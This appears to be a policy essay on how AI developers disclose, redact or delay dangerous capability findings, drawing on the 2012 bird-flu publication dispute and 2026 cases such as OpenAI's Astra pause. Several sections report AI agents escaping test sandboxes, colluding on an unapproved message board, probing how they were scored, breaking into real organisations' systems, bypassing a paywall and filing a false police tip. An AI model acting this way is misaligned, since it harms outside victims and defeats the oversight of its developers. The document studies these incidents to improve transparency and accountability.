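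The board changed its mind on 29 and 30 March. After reading revised versions, its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The US National Institutes of Health endorsed both decisions on 20 April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

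The pause continued for about seven more months. The researchers ended it in January 2013, a year after they had announced it.

### Why the board gave up on redaction

At Geneva, the main obstacle was practical. Laboratories in many countries watch for dangerous changes in bird flu, and they could have used the details to recognise a worrying strain. But nobody had settled who would choose the laboratories, what the criteria would be, or how to keep the information secret once so many laboratories had it. Participants thought a system for limited sharing might be useful in future, but they didn't think anyone could build one quickly enough.

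They also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

By March, the board had also changed its view of the danger. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the altered viruses in the revised papers didn't appear to be both highly lethal to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air. The majority also expected the details to help with surveillance, and feared other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding health information. The six dissenters thought someone could misuse Fouchier's paper in the near term, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of the details soon.

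If the majority was right, secrecy had made the viruses look more dangerous than they were. The public had read Fouchier's remark in the press but couldn't see the data that qualified it. Larch should be careful not to remove facts that make its own finding less alarming, such as the fact that three of the successes depended on a flaw the manufacturer has since patched.

Restricting access still had some use in the Paraphrase Project, even though its methods were familiar and its design tools were free to download. The case differed from the flu research mainly in what defenders needed. A DNA supplier could install the updated software without seeing any redesigned sequences, whereas a flu laboratory needed some of the same details that worried the board. The team could also reach DNA suppliers through an industry body.

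Both kinds of defender need to act on Larch's finding. Water companies need only a patch and some advice, so Larch can withhold the methods from them without making them less safe. Rival developers need the methods, so Larch must have a working system for giving them access. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said in February 2012 that it was very important to have such a system ready before the next case, and the board called for one that March. For Larch, that means choosing the gatekeeper and agreeing on the terms before it tests L4.

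### What the pause achieved

The pause gave governments and researchers a year to discuss rules they arguably should have had already. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing research that others could misuse. Epstein notes that the policy revived a 2007 proposal and applied no stricter standard to research that could start a pandemic than to less dangerous work, so it didn't really address the bird flu dispute.

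A second policy dealt with the dispute more directly. In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding experiments of this type, including that no safer method could answer the same question. Researchers had discussed a draft at a workshop in December 2012 and cited that workshop as one reason to resume their work, but they ended the pause a month before the final rules appeared.

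The pause had no outside judge. Late in 2012, three leading researchers called for work to restart, arguing that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. They may have been right, but they were judging their own work. The pause was also meant to last 60 days but had stretched to a year. Larch has tried to avoid both problems by having the UK institute confirm its safeguards and by setting the report's release date separately from the end of its own pause.

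Ehrlich (2014), a former member of the board, wrote in *H5N1* that people still hadn't agreed on how to oversee such research. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding a broader set of experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, complained to CIDRAP in February 2012 that the argument about publication had distracted people from the finding that a natural bird flu pandemic might be more likely than they had assumed. Larch could have the same trouble in April if reporters write mainly about the missing pages. It would help to publish the summary as a separate document and brief the water companies on it first.

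### Rules for redacting the report

Anyone publishing a redacted report should tell readers that something is missing, why, who has seen it and when somebody will reconsider the redaction. Wittmann and colleagues do part of this in two sentences of their 2026 follow-up. They state that the supplementary data could be hazardous and that researchers can request access through IBBIS, but they don't say who outside the team has checked the data or when anyone will review the restriction.

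Larch's notice could read:

> This section omits 11 pages containing prompts and software that could help someone get similar behaviour from models already on sale. The UK AI Security Institute and two other AI developers have read the full version. Researchers can apply to the non-profit for access. The non-profit will review the decision to omit these pages by 22 July 2027, or sooner if a model that anyone can download matches L4, and will publish the result.

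The page count lets readers notice if Larch removes half the report, and they can check the count against the separate hashes that Larch published for each section. If the exact count would reveal sensitive information, Larch can round it.

When Larch removes something on security grounds, the reason it gives has to describe a specific misuse, because "for security reasons" could justify removing an embarrassing email as well as an exploit. Larch should also separately mark anything it removes for commercial or legal reasons, so that readers don't mistake a trade secret for a danger.

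Naming the people who have read the full version lets journalists ask them whether the redactions are fair. At least one of those readers should compare the full and redacted versions line by line, as the participants in Geneva could. The WHO published those participants' names, which also let outsiders see that Fouchier and Kawaoka were among them.

Before release, Larch should give the redacted version to a capable outsider who hasn't seen the original and ask them to fill in the gaps. If they manage it in a few days, the redaction won't stop a serious attacker. Larch then has to either remove more or publish the missing pages, and by that point publishing may be better.

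The review date needs a default outcome in case nobody acts. The methods should be published by default, since they lose most of their value to attackers as models and safeguards change. An exploit against equipment that nobody will patch should stay secret by default, with a review every year until the equipment is out of use.

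## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra pause, August to September 2026

Larch is imaginary, but in August 2026 OpenAI did something close to the first half of Larch's plan. It announced that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerous, paused some work on it the same day, and published evidence a few weeks later. OpenAI hadn't promised to follow a disclosure procedure, so the case helps show which steps a developer takes unprompted and which it skips.

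### The announcement of 7 August

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in hacking by meeting either of two conditions:

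- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help. ("Hardened" systems have extra protection against attack.)
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only the goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

The announcement therefore gave the threshold and the domain but no measured result. Attackers could learn very little from such a broad domain, especially since Anthropic had described similar skills in Mythos Preview four months earlier. Customers could also use the rating for GPT-5.6 Sol to see where OpenAI's released models stood.

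The scope of the pause was much less clear. OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls, which could have meant most of the work or very little of it. Work could resume once it met the controls, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it did. OpenAI said government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model, but didn't name them. It published no hash commitment and set no date for releasing the results.

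Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the policy it was applying. A developer that rewrites its policy during a pause could move the threshold to suit itself, but OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on 1 September as on 7 August.

### How people received it

OpenAI gave the story first to Axios, whose *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking concerns. It also noted that in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had already told a security conference that the company was slowing its research in order to improve security.

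The missing evidence drew criticism within two days. Ali's (2026) headline sums up the complaint: *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private*.

In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several safety experts had already told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026) that the attack appeared to show OpenAI's models were at the Critical level, where the company had pledged to pause development. If they were right, OpenAI should have paused before it tested Astra. Comparing test scores for Astra and each of the July models would have helped outsiders judge the experts' claim, but OpenAI published none of those scores on 7 August.

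The wording "cannot rule out" was also hard to report accurately. On 18 August, Axios correctly wrote that Astra "may have reached" the critical tier. The next day, Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026) said that Astra "has hit" it, a conclusion OpenAI didn't reach publicly until 13 days later. Larch could reduce this risk by stating in its announcement which test would settle the question and when it expects the result.

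There is less evidence of how officials reacted. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", which doesn't show what the administration thought of the finding. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for passing a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, but he gave that interview the day before OpenAI's announcement, so he wasn't responding to Astra. A news report of 10 August, reprinted by his office as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), covered his call alongside the announcement.

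### Two overlapping pauses

The Astra pause is separate from the pause OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The purpose was to make its training systems harder to break out of. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) correctly linked this pause to the July attack.

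Because of what Astra might be able to do, OpenAI paused any work on the model that lacked the new controls. It set no time limit on the pause. On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold.

The two pauses overlapped. On 1 September, OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the two-week pause had covered some of Astra's training. The company had also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra and restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements.

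OpenAI's explanation of the late release also combined the two. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson said that everything had stopped after Hugging Face and that the company "then took extra time" to make the launch safe. Outsiders can't tell how many weeks of the delay were due to Astra's hacking ability. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, which makes Astra a weaker example of a developer stopping because of a capability finding.

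### What each document added

The 18 August post described the new safeguards in some detail. For example, if OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outsiders can use these details to judge how seriously OpenAI took the problem, but not to learn what Astra could do.

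| Date | Days since the announcement | New public evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | None, only the statement that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical | Every result |
| 18 August | 11 | None | Every result |
| 1 September | 25 | OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is Critical, a perfect benchmark score, two newly found flaws, and attacks on a browser and an operating system | Most scores and test conditions, and any outside test of hacking |
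| 3 September (launch) | 27 | Test designs, more scores, the time the attacks took, and one outside company's results | Product names, detailed configurations and how the exploits work |

The benchmark in the 1 September post was ExploitBench, which tests models on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen these flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was still reporting those two flaws to the software's maintainers when it published the post.

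OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a fuller and somewhat less dramatic account. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI acknowledged that such recall may have inflated the perfect score.

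OpenAI also left out a qualification about the browser attack in its 1 September post. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the real product's protections, and needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours. These are still very strong results, because OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. But a reader of the earlier post could easily have imagined something much quicker.

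The card added results from tests comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the models attacked software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own AI systems. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against 1. OpenAI withheld the software's names because all but one of the flaws were zero-days.

OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system for a similar reason, to protect systems that might still be unpatched. A good redaction notice gives a specific reason for withholding specific details, as OpenAI did here. But OpenAI gave no date for reviewing the decision. Its policy is usually to wait for the vendor's consent before disclosing, so the details could remain secret for a long time.

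### Whether outsiders confirmed the finding

No outside test of Astra's hacking ability was public until launch day, when the system card reported one by the security company Irregular. On a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's successes included attacks using previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In a separate test of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6.

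These results confirm that Astra was far better at hacking than OpenAI's previous model. They don't clearly confirm that it met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires exploits for "many hardened" systems or a new attack on hardened targets. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own tests did include successful attacks on hardened software. The difference from Irregular's results may come from the test conditions, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened". But OpenAI's detailed account covers only one browser and one operating system, which is a small sample to support "many". The conclusion may still be right, and OpenAI was probably wise to act on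 it early, but it rests mainly on tests that only OpenAI saw.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before launch. Its results in the card cover whether Astra stays within its instructions and whether people can follow its reasoning. The cybersecurity section includes no government test of Astra's hacking ability, although the institute had compared Mythos Preview's hacking skills with those of earlier models.

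It isn't clear who saw the evidence during the 25 days. The White House knew about the delay but may not have had the test results. The card gives no dates for Irregular's work. On 1 September OpenAI said a small group of testers, including the US government, would get access to Astra's full hacking abilities, but it declined to name the other organisations. It did report the flaws found in its expert-led tests to the affected maintainers, so that part of the procedure worked as it would for any software flaw.

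### Why the evidence came out when it did

OpenAI never promised a date for the evidence. On 1 September it said more details would come in the system card "at launch", and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company declined to say when that would be. The evidence's publication date therefore depended on when the product was ready.

A reduced hazard doesn't explain the timing well. The newly found flaws were still going through disclosure on 1 September, so OpenAI left out the details, which it could have done on 7 August. It could also have published the benchmark scores without waiting for Astra's new safeguards.

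OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish close to launch. Forlini reports that the company sees selling defensive security work as a critical source of revenue. Evidence that a model is exceptionally good at finding flaws was useful as advertising in early September, as well as being a warning in early August.

At least part of the delay may have a more innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI was still checking its results. It called its August results preliminary and says it ran further tests before reaching its conclusion. The second V8 test uses flaws disclosed between June and August, so OpenAI may not have finished it by 7 August. Publishing the perfect ExploitBench score early and on its own would have misled people. Waiting a few weeks to check a result is reasonable, but the developer should give that reason and a date.

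Such a promise would have constrained OpenAI very little. If it had promised on 7 August to publish within 30 days, it would have met the deadline with three days to spare. 25 days is short by the standards of software disclosure, where a vendor commonly gets 90. The promise would have mattered if the safeguards had taken six months, because the public would have known when to expect the evidence even though Astra wasn't ready to sell.

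### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

This finding concerned misbehaviour, so OpenAI had less reason to keep the evidence secret. It had already published similar evidence about the first Astra. The September system card reports that the UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the test, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

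The equivalent numbers for GPT-6.1 Astra would be especially useful. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and reported that it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Within a month, OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor for failing to stay within scope. Other developers would want to know whether the new model was worse than Astra or OpenAI had started testing more strictly.

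OpenAI has kept updating the system card for the first Astra. By 29 September it had added sections on two smaller models and a new product called dots, but GPT-6.1 Astra does not appear in the card's list of changes. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published those test results elsewhere. OpenAI normally publishes this kind of evidence when it launches a model, so there is no obvious due date for the evidence when it shelves one.

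## Telling an embargo from concealment

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little about GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests, or it may prefer not to discuss them. Outsiders can't easily tell, because withholding evidence looks much the same whether a developer is protecting the public or itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted part of the problem in September when he said that although the company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

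### Five signs

The most useful signs are things that an honest developer can do cheaply and a developer that wants silence would rather avoid.

| Sign | In a genuine embargo, the developer | A developer could imitate this by |
|---|---|---|
| Dated notice | Says when the problem occurred and when it found out | Giving only one of the two dates |
| Named recipients | Names at least one outside body that has the full evidence | Mentioning unnamed "partners" |
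| Stated hazard | Says who could misuse the withheld material, and how | Citing "security reasons" |
| Deadline | Sets a date for publication that doesn't depend on a product launch | Promising to publish "when appropriate" |
| Release without outside pressure | Publishes before a journalist, regulator or victim makes it | Publishing a day before a newspaper does |

The dated notice probably matters most, because without it nobody knows there is anything to ask about. The stated hazard helps separate hazardous evidence from evidence that is merely embarrassing. The last sign is visible only afterwards and is the hardest to judge, because some pressure nearly always exists.

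A missing sign of an embargo, such as named recipients or a deadline, doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI provided neither in its Astra pause, but it published a good deal of evidence within four weeks.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day, according to its later technical report and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

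On 26 August, 36 days after that notice, OpenAI published its full report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published their own reports the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR's inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described it as an attempt to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Developers might respond differently to each explanation. Hiding the answer key better would stop an agent from stealing it, but might do little about an agent that investigates whatever decides its score.

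OpenAI does fairly well on the five signs here. It gave a dated notice a day after identifying its agents, and it let a named outside body examine what had happened and disagree in public. Five weeks is a reasonable time for an investigation of this size, and Hugging Face needed some of that time to repair its systems. OpenAI deserves less credit for coming forward unprompted, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was presumably looking for the culprit.

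### Incidents that surfaced months later

OpenAI's notice led other developers to look through their own records, and a series of older incidents came out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models get into three organisations' systems | April onwards | 30 July | OpenAI's notice prompted Anthropic to check its logs |
| Gemini gets into three companies' systems | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal asked Google |
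| Claude sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic found it on 28 September |

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it started its review after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, four of them involving the same organisation. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't have withheld the results for long, although the earliest incident was about three months old.

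Anthropic also published unflattering details. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet, but took a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. A developer trying to protect its reputation would have left out the first two details, which would be of little use to attackers.

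Anthropic followed this in September with a longer assessment. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning rates". The models took these actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for real systems.

It is less clear how well Anthropic treated the organisations its models had attacked. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that one of them had not heard from Anthropic when the post appeared, but CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had told the affected organisations earlier that week. Telling the victim late is a different failure from telling the public late, and usually a worse one. An embargo exists to give somebody time to repair the damage, so it can't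 include withholding the information from the person who has to repair it.

The same objection applies to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. The government was not told until September. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what the agent saw or close the way in. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on when it noticed the intrusion.

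Google's case looks most like concealment. According to KTVU, Google disclosed the May break-ins only after the newspaper's inquiry. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case, and in the other two had found passwords and credentials in a public repository. The affected companies could have changed those passwords within hours, so the time needed for repairs can't explain about four months of silence. Google may not have known about the break-ins for some of that time, in which case it could have helped itself by saying when it found out.

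Meta's case is harder to classify as an embargo or concealment. On 5 August it said that a setup mistake in a test by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, had let its Muse model get into another company's systems. The statement came two weeks after OpenAI's notice, when a developer with a similar incident had good reason to expect questions.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

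In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and filled in its tip form, pretending to be someone who might have seen a suspect. Police found the tip in a spam folder, and nobody had acted on it.

Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days after Claude sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published a report on 9 October, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) and Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. Anthropic had also briefed the White House. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

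Almost all of that delay came from a failure to notice, and only the last 11 days could count as withholding. But this distinction gives developers an easy excuse, because a developer that never checks its logs can truthfully say that it published everything it knew. The developer should therefore also state in its notice how it searched and which records it hasn't yet checked.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents first. In September, the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently blame OpenAI. A complete public record of each developer's incidents would make such cases easier to attribute.

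In its October report, Anthropic said it would report new incidents as it found them. Sixteen days later, on 25 October, Axios reported that Claude had bypassed a paywall on a Georgia state website and collected vote totals during an internal statistics project. The totals were public but normally required a fee, and Anthropic says Claude didn't touch voter records. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) describes Anthropic as confirming the story, while Hindustan Times describes it as disclosing the incident. Georgia officials also spoke to Axios, so the state already knew. It is unclear whether Anthropic had meant to publish anyway, a common difficulty with the fifth sign.

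### What was new in Anthropic's filing

On 26 October, Anthropic published the filing for its share offering. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters story, the filing revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month, and that four of its models had got out of tests and into real computer systems. The story called the test failures "previously undisclosed".

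That label seems mostly wrong. Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, and Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Both the July post and the filing traced the failures to a testing partner's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had also announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments. Some details in the filing may have been new, such as the session lengths of 10 to 34 hours. But a reader who relied on the story would have thought that Anthropic had hidden four break-ins until securities law required it to disclose them.

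The training delay appears to have been new. Anthropic mentioned it among the risks to its business and said it was meant to better protect the model's weights from theft. Companies often change their schedules, and improving security before a large training run is an ordinary precaution, so the lack of an earlier announcement isn't strong evidence of concealment. Not announcing the delay earlier would be more serious if an attempted theft had prompted it, because other developers might then need a warning.

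The filing shows only some signs of a genuine embargo. It gave the reason for the delay, but reports of the filing include no start or end date. Anthropic also had a legal incentive to mention the delay, since a company that omits an important fact from a prospectus can be liable to investors.

### A pause with no finding behind it

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Scripps News, Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect the weights.

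Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls it "proactive" and contrasts it with OpenAI's September pause, which followed a model's unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI had evidence of that incident, which it could publish or withhold. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has no evidence of a triggering incident to release, and it would be unfair to accuse the company of hiding any.

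The public still has to take the pause itself on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. It has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, but the post notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone will check this.

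Anthropic could answer most of this with fairly little effort. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has begun working with evaluators embedded in its offices. One of them could look at the training schedule now and, in January, report when training began. Anthropic could also publish a hash of its criteria for resuming.

Tech Trenches also argues that the October filing and the November essay describe the same delay, presented first to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as leadership on safety. The dates are consistent with this, since a company that had decided by October to move a November start to January could well have called that a delay of "more than a month". But the filing, as reported, gave only the theft of weights as a reason, whereas in November Amodei also mentioned alignment, and other reports treated the October delay as one that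 had already happened. Anthropic could easily clarify whether there was one delay or two. If there were two, they add up to at least ten weeks.

The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them at the day's close. When a pause brings good publicity, exaggeration is a bigger worry than concealment, and the same details would help address both.

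Anthropic may be able to release more evidence on two related matters. According to Tech Trenches, it is holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Presumably it has test results showing that the present filters aren't good enough, and it could publish how often prompts got through without publishing the prompts themselves. METR reviewed how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and reported on 5 November that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they also need to know whether it was dangerous or commercially valuable.

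### Laws that limit the delay

Developers made most of these disclosures on their own schedule. Four sets of rules now put some limit on that.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Loss of control, or interference with a model's weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; exempt from public-records requests |
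| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | A new state office |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for first reports under a voluntary code | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, which have a duty of confidentiality |
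| US securities rule on cyber incidents, adopted in 2023 | An incident affecting a listed company's own systems that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Everyone |

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near that. The attack might still fall under the clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. But the deception must also show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased, which lawyers could dispute for a long time.

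The EU's code of practice fits July's events better. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack.

Safety incident reports to California's emergency services office are mostly confidential. The office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects dangerous details, but it also means that a developer may have reported an incident promptly and in full without the public knowing, so outsiders can't treat public silence as proof that the developer told nobody. Developers could help by saying that they had filed a report, even if they couldn't say what was in it.

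Of the four rules, only the securities rule requires prompt publication, but it was written for companies that suffer attacks. Google's parent company was already listed when Gemini broke into other companies' systems in May. However important the incident was, the rule probably didn't apply, because the affected systems weren't the parent company's own.

It does contain a good model for an embargo. A company can delay its report if the US attorney general tells the regulator in writing that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the attorney general can add a final period of up to 60 days on national-security grounds, for a total of up to 120. A longer delay requires an order from the regulator. The company can't grant itself a delay,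 and it has to publish if officials do nothing. Even without a delay, it can leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder the repair.

### Findings that have harmed nobody

Larch's L4 broke into copies of water treatment networks in a test. Nobody was hurt, no real system was damaged, and the model didn't deceive anyone. None of the four incident rules would clearly require Larch to report this.

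Other parts of SB 53 come closer. Large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. If Larch assessed L4 in January, the state might get a confidential summary around April, about when the public report was due.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Larch could legally say nothing about L4 for a while, but it would take a legal risk by telling reporters that none of its models was dangerous. The law protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, so a finding could come out even if Larch hid it.

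Developers must also publish risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and describe and justify any redactions as far as security allows. This resembles the redaction notice that Larch planned, but the requirement doesn't cover a model that stays unreleased. The EU has a similar gap, because its main safety report is due when a model goes on the market. The AI Office has broad powers to request documents, but it needs a reason before it can use them.

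New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered events such as a critical failure of a developer's controls, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Nobody had to have been harmed. A model's escape from a test might have qualified, but L4's behavior probably wouldn't have, because it did what its testers asked.

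Ordinary securities law may make more pauses public than any of these safety laws. A listed company has to tell investors about important risks in its regular reports, and stopping work on a flagship model can easily be one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes the October delay as a choice that might slow the company's progress and affect its revenue. But investors need to know what a pause will cost, and that information reveals little about what the model can do.

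Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would address some of this. Scripps News reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments to cover models that developers use only internally, which would include L4. He also wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. But according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October would have overridden state rules on incident reporting. Two days after Politico reported on the draft, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part.
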